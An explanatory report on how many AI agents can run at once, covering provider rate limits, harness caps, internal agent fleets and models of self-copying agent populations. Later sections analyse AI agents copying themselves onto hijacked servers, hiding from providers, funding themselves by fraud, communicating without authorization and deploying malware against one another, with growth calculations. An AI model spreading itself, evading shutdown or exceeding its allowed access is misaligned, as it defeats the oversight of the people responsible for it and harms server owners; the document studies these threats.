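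When an account exceeds a per-minute limit, the server usually refuses the request with a 429 error, which often includes the number of seconds to wait. The agent's process is still running and its context is still on the operator's machine, so a well-written harness waits and tries again. If 100 agents share an allowance big enough for 88, none of them has to stop, but they average 3.5 requests per minute instead of four.

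A harness that immediately retries failed requests can keep an OpenAI account at its rate limit, because unsuccessful requests also count towards the limit. OpenAI recommends waiting longer after each failure and adding a small random delay, so that many agents don't all retry at the same moment.

OpenAI's servers return error 503 when the model itself is overloaded, which can happen even when a customer's agents are well within every limit. Anthropic likewise describes its limits as maximum allowed usage and doesn't guarantee that the capacity will be available.

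When an account reaches its monthly spending cap, Anthropic pauses its access until the first day of the next month, unless the customer obtains a higher cap. Claude Code subscriptions have separate usage limits. If a workflow hits one, the affected agents normally wait, no new ones start, and the run continues automatically after the limit resets.

Providers also queue work that isn't urgent. Anthropic lets an organisation have 200,000 to 500,000 requests waiting in its batch service, and OpenAI caps the total number of input tokens in its queue. These queues suit large sets of separate questions much better than they suit agents, which need each answer before they can take the next step. One OpenAI option has a two-hour completion window, so a session with 43 model calls, the median in AgentX, could take three and a half days if every call used the whole window.

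### Caps in the harness and on the operator's own server

The harness often has its own, much lower cap. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, Codex allows six agent threads at once by default. Its default nesting depth is one, so sub-agents don't normally start their own sub-agents. Inventive HQ and *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)* both reported in mid-2026 that a Claude Code workflow can run up to 16 agents at a time and 1,000 in total. The limit of 16, which is lower on computers with few CPU cores, protects the user's machine, and the limit of 1,000 stops a faulty script from starting agents forever.

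Caps like these can allow a very large total if they apply to each parent separately. In OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness, an agent can by default have five active sub-agents, which can start others down to a depth of five, according to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*. A full tree would have 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 sub-agents. claudefa.st reported that Claude Code also gained nesting up to five levels deep in June 2026.

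The account would probably reach its usage limits before anyone filled such a tree. Each sub-agent sends its own requests, and in Claude Code these count towards the same usage limits as the main conversation, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. A user, or an agent that can edit the harness's settings, may be able to raise the cap on sub-agents, but only the provider can raise the account's rate limit.

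An operator who runs their own server also has a cap on requests, but sets it themselves. vLLM has a setting for the maximum number of sequences in one pass, and NVIDIA's Vera Rubin configuration, with 1,023 requests per decoding GPU, is a high example. When the server reaches the cap, it queues further requests instead of refusing them. The operator can raise the cap for free, but how much this helps depends only on context memory.

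### Agents that consist of a few text files

*Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that agents could spread by using API access in this way. Its main example is OpenClaw, a harness that anyone can download for free. The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 KB. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, they contain standing instructions, notes on tools, a description of the agent's character, and its memories.

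The essay describes a hypothetical user who tells her agent to copy itself to a server at a cloud company while she sleeps. The agent uses her login to create a virtual server, downloads OpenClaw, copies its own files over and starts the program. There are now two instances with the same instructions and memories. The agent's files are about a millionth the size of the weights of a 27-billion-parameter model. The copy needs no GPU because it sends its requests to a provider.

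The essay focuses on agents that do this outside human control. It acknowledges that RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, had already considered this possibility under the name "API only". Such agents might cover their costs through free hosting offers, paid work, donations or fraud. Because an agent can edit its own files, the copies would differ, and those best at spreading would become more common over time. According to the essay, the likely harm is comparable to that of computer viruses and much less serious than that of a powerful model copying its own weights.

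Some replies question whether such agents could earn enough to cover their costs. One commenter who runs an OpenClaw agent argues that it needs an expensive frontier model to be effective, and doubts that there is enough easy money in cryptocurrency scams to support many copies. Another expects agents to leave each copy with little money, and gives the example of a parent that divides funds for 500 million tokens among 100 copies. Each copy would get 5 million tokens, which one of the agents in the rate-limit example would use in about nine minutes, counting cached input.

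But a copy doesn't have to work at that pace. OpenClaw agents wake up about every 30 minutes to check for work. If each check takes one call with 8,500 tokens of context, 5 million tokens last 12 days. The objection about cost is therefore much stronger against a large population of busy agents than against a large population of mostly idle ones.

Accounts may be a bigger obstacle than money. A third commenter reports that almost no agent they had used could pass a common test for telling humans from programs, and expects similar trouble with registering for cloud services and obtaining API keys. Rate limits strengthen this objection, because all copies using one key share one allowance, and a new account often starts with a small one. A growing population has to keep opening accounts or stealing keys, and each new account or stolen key gives the provider another chance to notice.

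The provider could then close the account, which would stop every copy that relied on it. For this reason, Pan and colleagues did not count copies that depend on a provider. The essay responds that an agent can switch to another provider, or disguise its requests among the tens of trillions of tokens that providers handle each day. In the comments, however, its author agrees that in the first wave the few companies with good enough models would have "a very powerful point of intervention", and puts the chance of serious harm in 2026 below 20%. Another reply warns that blocking most copies but not all would favour those that are hardest to block, much as antibiotics can favour resistant bacteria.

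The argument depends mainly on how long agents need a particular provider. If models with public weights are good enough, an agent can buy access from any of the companies that host them, and no single provider can shut it down. The commenter who runs an OpenClaw agent expected such models to match the frontier models of early 2026 within six to nine months.

Palisade's experiment in May gives this some support, because the smaller Qwen model could already copy itself to poorly protected servers. The experiment didn't test whether an agent could earn money, keep its accounts open and avoid attention for weeks, which would be much harder.

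## Fleets of thousands at AI companies: how agent counts outgrow hardware

A company that runs its own model on its own GPUs has no provider to limit its requests. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had run about 10,000 agents on a single mathematics problem, and Anthropic disclosed that it had about 30,000 agents running at any one time on its main internal platform. That July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that staff had started for training and evaluation communicated without authorization, in the incident that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

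### Ten thousand agents on one mathematics problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that they can, along with a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

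OpenAI launched the effort on 1 September, using an unreleased model that was still in training. It divided the agents into groups and set them to work on every open problem from the famous Millennium Prize list of 2000, plus a few other questions. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group.

One group of nearly 100 agents resolved a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem, moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the new result. The group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and the Lean version took another 17 hours.

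Putting more agents on Navier–Stokes therefore meant less work on other problems. Partway through, OpenAI also switched the agents to a version of the model that had been trained further.

The agents wrote about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes, out of 300 billion on all the problems. If 10,000 agents wrote those 130 billion over the full 88 hours, each averaged 41 tokens per second. The group probably took some time to reach its full size. If all 10,000 agents wrote them in only the last 38 hours, each averaged 95 tokens per second. The agents sent 2.7 million messages, or one for every 48,000 output tokens, so most of their output was probably their own reasoning.

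According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI's executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours use 880,000 agent-hours, so each million dollars works out to $1.14 per agent-hour. At several million dollars, an agent-hour would cost several times the $0.11 to $0.77 in the AgentX results.

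### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

Anthropic's figure comes from its post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes measures for the public to follow. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work in August on the company's most-used internal platform. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the same number. The count leaves out any agents on Anthropic's other internal platforms and those that customers run. Mint doesn't explain whether it counts sub-agents separately or includes agents that are waiting for a person.

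OpenAI's 10,000 agents worked toward one goal for a few days, while Anthropic's worked on many different jobs throughout August. Thirty thousand agents running all month use about 22 million agent-hours, 25 times the most that OpenAI's group could have used.

Mint also reports that Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions that month. If all of them came from these 30,000 agents, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds. The agents in the rate-limit example made a request every 15 seconds. A decision may not be exactly the same as a request, but the difference suggests that many of the 30,000 agents spent much of their time waiting. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) cites a later Anthropic study that also found long waits: in an interactive session, Claude is idle 80% of the time, waiting for a person to answer.

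By August, interactive agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour that employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). The hours of all agents, interactive and autonomous together, had first overtaken employees' hours in March, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian report on the study. If the two were about equal then, the ratio of all agent hours to employee hours rose at least sixfold in five months, doubling every two months or faster. The workforce was also growing, so total agent hours rose even more. These hours measure computation and tool use, some of which may have been useless.

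Spending grew even faster. In *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Rai reports figures from Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing. At customer prices, the value of the company's own use of Claude rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, doubling about once a month. In April it overtook monthly personnel expenses, excluding shares. The number of agents probably rose less, because the value also rises when each agent uses more tokens or a more expensive model.

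### The number of agents as a formula

The number of agents that a company can keep supplied with output depends on four quantities:

number of agents = chips × share of chips given to agents × tokens per second per chip ÷ average tokens per second each agent uses

Only the first factor is a number of machines. The second reflects a decision about how to use them. The third depends on the model and the serving software, although newer chips also raise it. The last is an average over an agent's lifetime, including time spent waiting, so an agent that writes 50 tokens per second but is idle 80% of the time counts as using 10 per second.

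In the benchmarks, a rack of 72 GB300 GPUs running DeepSeek V4 Pro could serve 4,140 agents at AgentPerf's original lowest service level, or about 1,500 sessions in the AgentX configuration. At those rates, 30,000 agents would fit on eight to 20 racks. Anthropic could need many more racks, because its models may well need more hardware per agent and it may want its agents to run faster.

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and uses 5% of them for agents. Each chip produces 1,000 output tokens per second, somewhat less than each of DeepSeek's decoding GPUs did in early 2025. If an agent uses 20 tokens per second on average, the company can run 25,000 agents. The table shows how many agents it can run if all four quantities change.

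| | Before | After | Effect on the number of agents | Time the change takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 20,000 | × 2 | Months or years |
| Share given to agents | 5% | 20% | × 4 | Hours |
| Tokens per second per chip | 1,000 | 3,000 | × 3 | Weeks for each software gain |
| Tokens per second per agent | 20 | 10 | × 2 | Seconds, by starting more agents |
| Number of agents | 25,000 | 1,200,000 | × 48 | |

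The company has twice as many chips and 48 times as many agents. Their total output rises only 24-fold, from 500,000 to 12 million tokens per second, because halving the tokens each agent uses per second lets the same chips run twice as many agents without increasing total output.

The formula treats the four quantities as independent, but speeding up each agent's output usually lowers each chip's total output. A company can also start more agents than the formula gives if it lets some of them wait.

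### How fast each factor can change

Starting agents is the quickest change, since one command can launch thousands of harness processes. Moving chips from one job to another takes longer, mostly because someone has to decide what to stop. If the servers already hold the right model, the operator only has to send them different requests. Otherwise the operator also has to deploy the model on them. OpenAI moved its agents to Navier–Stokes during an effort that lasted less than four days.

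A company that gives 5% of its chips to agents can increase that share at most 20-fold, which would leave none for training models or serving customers.

Software gains take more engineering. The changes to vLLM and SGLang that nearly doubled throughput on some servers arrived over weeks, and an operator who installs such an update benefits on every chip at once. The chip's speed limits how many times engineers can repeat such gains.

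Adding chips is the slowest way to run more agents. An operator can rent a GPU within minutes if one is free, but then nobody else can use it. The world's supply of GPUs grows only as fast as manufacturers can make chips and data centres can find power for them. *Our latest work*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, noted in November 2026 that demand for AI chips "continues to outstrip supply". The rise in H100 rents since January fits this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* lists chip fabrication, power grid expansion and bandwidth between chips as possible limits on AI progress.

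In early 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips was growing about 2.3-fold a year, which would be a rise of about 75% in eight months. Growth may have sped up since then. In the eight months from January to September 2026, the value of Anthropic's internal use rose more than 250-fold.

Even a very fast expansion of Anthropic's own hardware would explain little of this growth. If its computing power had quadrupled in those eight months and better software had tripled the output of each chip, the share of chips serving internal use would still have had to rise about 21-fold, assuming the same mix of models and prices. That is possible only if the share was below 5% in January. The company could not then repeat the increase, because even if the share had started at 2%, it would already have passed 40%. Growth this fast is therefore a sign that a company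 is putting existing chips to new use, and the growth has to slow once most of those chips are running agents.

### When no spare capacity is left

In the example, the company's first 500 chips for agents produce at most 500,000 tokens per second. If it runs 10,000 agents that each use 20, they take up 200,000 and leave 60% of the capacity idle. Another 15,000 agents can start without slowing the others down. After that, as in the A100 example, the total stays the same:

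| Agents | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 20 |
| 25,000 | 500,000 | 20 |
| 50,000 | 500,000 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 500,000 | 5 |

A company that reports 100,000 agents on these chips gets no more output from them than one that reports 25,000, and it may get less if the agents' contexts no longer fit in memory.

If the agents work on separate tasks, spreading the same output over four times as many of them does not reduce the total. Each task takes four times as long, but four times as many are in progress. If the agents all work on one task, the result depends on how well they can divide it.

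### What a larger team achieves

Agents working on the same problem may try the same idea or have to wait for each other's results, and they spend time reading each other's messages. The newsletter Understanding AI describes tests from the system card of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, in which going from one agent to ten improved results the most and adding more helped much less. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

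Noam Brown, who works on groups of agents at OpenAI, was similarly cautious about the Navier–Stokes result. He had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents, and thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hadn't tested this because running thousands of agents is expensive. Brown gave most of the credit to the model: "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent."

Economists describe this kind of diminishing return with a parameter, λ, that measures how well workers can divide a task. A team of n agents finishes faster than one agent by a factor of

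speed-up = n^λ

Ten agents finish ten times as fast as one if λ = 1, and no faster than one if λ = 0. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is about what economists find for teams of people. The table shows what those values imply.

| Agents | Speed-up if λ = 0.5 | Speed-up if λ = 0.7 | Contribution per agent, compared with one working alone |
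|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 32 to 50% |
| 100 | 10 | 25 | 10 to 25% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 126 | 3 to 13% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 631 | 1 to 6% |

On this basis, 1,000 agents would have needed 12 to 18 days to do the work that OpenAI's 10,000 did in 88 hours, but would have used only a third to a half as many agent-hours. This estimate is rough at best, because OpenAI used a different model for Navier–Stokes and λ may not stay the same up to 10,000 agents.

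The formula assumes that every agent keeps its full speed. If the chips have no spare capacity, quadrupling the team cuts each agent to a quarter of its speed. The team's rate of progress is then multiplied by 4^λ ÷ 4, which is 0.5 to 0.66 for Ord's values, so the larger team would take one and a half to two times as long as the smaller one. An operator with full servers and one urgent task should therefore probably stop some agents.

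Some results are more favourable to large teams. In a paper released on 17 September, researchers at Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, compared teams of agents with single agents that had plenty of time and resources. Understanding AI reports that the teams scored higher on certain benchmarks, and that only the team finished one of the tasks. Teams helped most on long tasks where the agents could check their progress. The evidence covers only a few tasks, but if this holds more widely, some teams can do things that one agent can't do at any speed, and λ alone would understate their value.

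Agents can also check their progress on a proof in Lean, because the computer accepts or rejects each step. They can check their work on many software tasks in a similar way, by running the tests. Agents can divide such work into parts and discard the parts that fail, so one agent's mistake need not mislead the rest.

The situation is different when a team has to agree on one answer. Researchers at NTT Research and Harvard tested this with a game in which each agent sees only part of a national flag and the group has to work out which country it belongs to. According to Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, a Croatian report on the study, the agents exchanged guesses directly or through a manager. The game ended when at least 85% of the agents had agreed for three rounds in a row, or when they ran out of steps.

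The best team size was 16. Smaller teams didn't collect enough evidence to decide, while larger ones split into opposing camps, each of which took agreement among its own members as confirmation. Any group of agents that relies on consensus runs this risk, but the best size of 16 is specific to this game and its rules. It doesn't apply to 10,000 agents writing separate parts of a proof, and even less to 30,000 working on unrelated tasks.

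Another test put 50 agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol into the video game Minecraft and gave them three hours to build a thriving civilisation. They failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*. Zombies killed many of them on the first night, and the group gave up much of what it had planned. At one point, four agents spent 11 minutes choosing who would apply one piece of fertiliser to a block of wheat. The test is a good example of how coordination can use up time, but without a smaller team for comparison it can't show that 50 agents were too many.

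The same problem limits what an experiment in *When AI builds itself* can show about team size. Several Claude agents worked in parallel on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and shared their findings. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do in about a week of work, while the agents closed 97%. Humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's production models.

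The agents used about $18,000 of computing power over 800 hours in total, or $22.50 per agent-hour. That is far more than it costs to serve a coding agent in the AgentX results. The difference may come partly from the experiments, because agents that do AI research also use chips to train and test models. A company that uses more of its chips to run research agents has fewer left for their experiments.

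The time people have to review agents' work can also become the limit. Wilmers and colleagues found that even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their work week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Many now build tools to keep track of their agents instead. Anthropic's monitoring relies on software for the same reason. It flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity each week, and about 50 of them reach a person.

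METR, an independent research organisation, spent 11 weeks studying AI development at Anthropic and published its findings in November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI and none of it to faster growth in training compute.

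Doubling the pace of research is a large effect, but small next to a 250-fold rise in the value of internal use. The comparison is loose because much of that use went to sales, legal work and other tasks that don't improve models, and because benchmark scores may lag behind extra research. Still, a company with ten times as many agents doesn't necessarily get ten times as much research done.

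## What copies on one server add to the growth of a self-copying population

A population of agents that copies itself from server to server can also start extra agents on every server it takes over. In the simplest model, these extra agents multiply the population's size once but leave its growth rate unchanged, even though they appear within seconds.

### Palisade's simulator

After its 2026 experiment, Palisade Research built a public simulator to show what would happen if agents spread as easily on the internet as they had in the laboratory. Palisade described it in a post on X on 8 May. In the simulator, each model keeps its measured replication time and success rate, every copy makes further copies, and the targets never run out. Claude Opus produced 13,000 simulated replicas in 12 hours, a figure The Decoder also reports in *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

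The number is consistent with attempts that take about 45 minutes each. If 81% of attempts succeed, as they did for Opus 4.6, the number of copies grows by a factor of 1.81 per round on average. Sixteen rounds fit into 12 hours, and 1.81^16 is about 13,300.

Palisade calls the result a ceiling, and these assumptions make it a very high one. The Qwen model that Opus installed in the experiment needs two H100s, so 13,000 replicas would occupy 26,000 H100s. Almost 6,000 of the replicas would appear in the last 45 minutes, and the agents would have to find a vulnerable server with suitable GPUs for each one.

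The simulator also treats every copy as if it were as capable as Opus. In the experiment, the copies ran on Qwen, which succeeded in only 19% of its own attempts. If the original agent succeeded at Opus's rate and all its copies at Qwen's, 16 rounds would produce about 65 replicas instead of 13,000.

Qwen's 19% success rate did not hold along a chain. Leaving out refusals, Air and colleagues measured 9% on the second hop and 6% on the third. Each hop had a different target, so the later targets may have been harder. If 6% were typical and each attempt took 54 minutes, the average for a hop between real machines, the population would double every 10.7 hours, compared with every 3.6 hours at 19%.

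### Ten agents on every server

The simulator counts one replica per server. A two-level model can also count the agents that share a server. This model is only an illustration and, like the simulator, has unlimited targets and no defenders.

Each server fills to K agents within seconds or minutes and then stops, usually because it has no memory left for more contexts. One of the K agents tries to take over another server, and each attempt takes 54 minutes. Then

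total agents = K × number of servers

If every attempt succeeds, the number of servers doubles every 54 minutes. Running ten agents on each server (K = 10) keeps the population ten times as large as it would be with one agent per server, but doesn't change the doubling time. A factor of ten equals 3.3 doublings, so the population reaches any given size about three hours sooner.

If 33% of attempts succeed, as they did for the smaller Qwen model, the number of servers grows 1.33-fold per round and the doubling time is

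54 minutes × ln 2 ÷ ln 1.33 = 131 minutes

The gain from ten agents per server is then about seven hours.

| Time to reach | One agent per server | Ten agents per server |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 agents, every attempt succeeds | 9.0 hours | 6.0 hours |
| 1 million agents, every attempt succeeds | 17.9 hours | 14.9 hours |
| 1,000 agents, 33% succeed | 21.8 hours | 14.5 hours |
| 1 million agents, 33% succeed | 43.6 hours | 36.3 hours |

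Raising K from 10 to 100 would only double the gain, and the work done would rise less than the number of agents.

### If the extra agents help to take over servers

The model assumes that nine of the ten agents contribute nothing to the next takeover. If they do contribute, K also raises the growth rate, and the gain keeps growing. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, expects something like this. In a post that Palisade Research shared, he called compute "food" for future agents because it lets them run more copies and so become smarter.

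Here are three ways to use ten agents, with 54-minute attempts and a 33% chance of success for each agent:

| What the ten agents on each server do | Growth in servers per round | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| One attacks and nine do other work | 1.33-fold | 131 minutes |
| All ten attack the same target | 1.98-fold | 55 minutes |
| Each attacks a different target | 4.3-fold | 26 minutes |

The second row assumes that the ten attempts are independent, which gives a 2% chance that all of them fail. Agents with the same weights and similar instructions would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the real chance would be higher.

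In the third row, the agents would slow each other down because they share a GPU and a network connection. Sending 54 GB of weights to ten servers at 1 gigabit per second takes at least 72 minutes, compared with seven minutes for one server. If these delays stretched a round to two hours, the number of servers would double about once an hour, still more than twice as fast as with a single attacker. Targets that downloaded the weights from a public site would avoid the delay from the shared connection.

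Palisade's experiment can't show which row is closest, because each server had only one target to attack. It does show one way an extra instance can help, which is by starting the copying with a fresh context, as the Qwen agents' sub-agents did. But Air and colleagues didn't test the Qwen models without sub-agents, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Better evidence comes from a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself between machines. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built one that runs a freely available model on the GPUs it takes over (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026). They ran it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines with common weaknesses. On average, it found 31.3 weaknesses, gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4.

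In *Import AI 467*, Clark (2026) quotes the team's explanation that when one replica fails to break into a machine, others try again and may find a different way in. He puts the success rate for exploiting a weakness at about 53%. By the end of the week, the number of machines the worm had taken over was 74% of the number of weaknesses it had found. If 53% is the rate for a single attempt, retries probably account for the difference between the two figures.

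Their benefit seems to have been limited, however. If attempts were independent, two at 53% would succeed 78% of the time, and the worm had a whole week. Some machines were probably too hard for this model no matter how many replicas tried. So extra agents probably speed up takeovers, but by less than the table suggests. The retrying replicas were spread over several machines, so a test with more agents on a single server might turn out differently.

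A large K helps in the search for vulnerable GPU servers because agents can easily divide the work. But if there are few such servers, more searchers only exhaust them sooner. In the two-level model with 33% success, a population reaches 20 servers in nine and a half hours, whereas Guan and colleagues' worm had up to a week to reach about as many machines.

### How long each server has to survive

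Once defenders start shutting servers down, the population grows only if the average server produces more than one new server before they find it. If each attempt takes 54 minutes and succeeds 33% of the time, a server needs 164 minutes on average to produce a new one. If defenders shut servers down sooner than that, the population shrinks, whether each server holds one agent or a hundred. More agents per server help only if they speed up takeovers or make the server harder to find.

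Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant, which found that companies typically take 10 days to detect an intrusion. That would leave time for many takeovers. But ordinary intruders don't usually copy a language model onto each machine, and doing so creates a lot of network traffic. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, calls Palisade's test environments "soft jelly" and expects much weaker results in a company with even a medium level of monitoring.

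Guan and colleagues put the attacker's marginal cost per infection at zero because the computing power is stolen. But extra agents could make detection easier, since the server's owner may notice a sudden slowdown or a higher bill.

### Seconds or an hour per generation

The generation time of a population is the typical time from the start of a parent to the start of its offspring. It can be a few seconds if every new agent process counts as offspring, but it is nearly an hour if only a new server with its own copy of the model counts.

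Only the longer time is useful for projecting growth beyond one server. On a server with room for ten agents, a population that doubles every ten seconds stops doubling after about half a minute. If it could continue at that rate for 54 minutes, it would double 324 times and contain far more agents than there are atoms in the observable universe.

The number of generations also depends on whether each new server or each new process counts as one. Palisade's chain across four machines had three server generations. One version of the prompt told each agent to start a sub-agent, which then started the first agent on the next server. A chain of that kind has six process generations in three hops.

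Guan and colleagues count a new generation each time their worm spreads from one machine to another, and it reached up to seven generations in a run. The longest line of descent averaged 5.1 generations per run, so each generation took at most 33 hours on average. Many of the infected machines were too weak to run a model, so the copy of the agent on such a machine sent its requests to a model on an infected GPU server. Seven generations of infected machines could therefore involve fewer than seven generations of model copies.

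A dispute about Anthropic's research depends partly on the same distinction. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's William Zhou and Daniel Freeman reported tests on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), agents using the freely available model GLM-5.2 completed the whole copying process on all eight machines in four of five trials. The devices had an open port that required no login. The model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the devices were too small to run it.

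Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication. He is right if self-replication requires copies that can direct their own spread, because the small devices couldn't run the model that directed it. The result is more impressive as a test of whether an agent can carry out all the steps of copying. Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real-world success because of the open port.

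### Many machines for one model

A single agent can also need several machines if they are small. Zhou and Freeman split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes, which together generated 0.39 tokens per second. At that rate, a reply of 150 tokens would take more than six minutes. If the boxes serve one agent at a time, K in the two-level model is one fifteenth of an agent per device.

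Such devices are common. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* mentions Kimwolf, a network of hijacked machines that included more than 1.8 million Android devices in 2025. At 15 devices per copy, 1.8 million devices could run 120,000 copies of the model. If every copy ran at the speed seen in Anthropic's test, together they would generate about 47,000 tokens per second, roughly as much as three of DeepSeek's eight-GPU decoding nodes did in early 2025. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but a population of 120,000 agents could clearly have very little computing power.

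Anthropic's researchers expect replicators on such devices to spread slowly, according to The Straits Times article *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Cybernews reports that they call one possible form a "digital slime mold", but also consider a powerful model that breaks into data centres quickly. The slow kind would be hard to remove because it has no central machine to switch off, while the fast kind would need a steady supply of GPU servers.

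### Agents that stop together

Ten agents on one server are poor units for tracing how a population spreads and changes. They use the same weights, so any weakness in the model affects them all. They differ only in their instructions, contexts and stored notes, and they all stop when somebody switches the server off.

If defenders have a 50% chance of finding any given server, ten agents on one server have a 50% chance of all being wiped out together. If the ten agents were on ten separate servers, and defenders found each server independently, the chance of all ten being wiped out would be about one in 1,000. The number of separate deployments therefore matters more to a defender than the number of agents.

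Agents on different machines can share this risk if they rely on a model running on the same server. In Anthropic's test, switching off the one server with the directing model would have stopped the spread to all eight devices. If the owner of an infected GPU server cleans it, the weaker machines that relied on its model may keep their files and agent processes, but they can't do anything that requires the model until they reach another deployment.

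### Instructions and notes that survive the server

Instances with identical weights can still behave differently. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an experiment in which Anthropic ran three instances of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. The instances were told to move a shared Python program to another language, but their instructions conflicted, and they deployed self-replicating malware against one another. Because the researchers designed the conflict, the test doesn't show how often this would happen otherwise, but it shows that instructions alone can lead instances of one model to act against each other.

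Instructions can also pass from server to server, as the prompt did in Palisade's chain. If agents edit the instructions they pass on, those instructions can evolve. *Personality Self-Replicators* adds that different agents can combine their files, so lineages would not have sharp boundaries. Useful notes could then outlast both the agent that wrote them and its server, if an agent copied them to another server first.

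The weights don't have to stay the same from one copy to the next, since Opus installed Qwen in some runs. A line of descent can therefore consist of instructions and notes that move between models, although according to the essay, the underlying model's abilities will probably limit what any set of files can achieve.

This gives a server with ten agents another possible advantage. If each agent tries a different approach and writes down what works, the one that breaks into the next server can pass its notes on. Suppose one agent's notes raised the success rate from 33% to 66%. In the two-level model, servers with those notes would double every 74 minutes instead of every 131. After a day, a population that started with the notes would have about 370 times as many servers as one without them, whereas running ten agents per server gives only ten times as many agents.

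It is uncertain whether agents could find and preserve such improvements. Palisade's agents passed on the same prompt at every hop, so there was no variation for selection to act on. A note that helped against one server might also be useless against the next.
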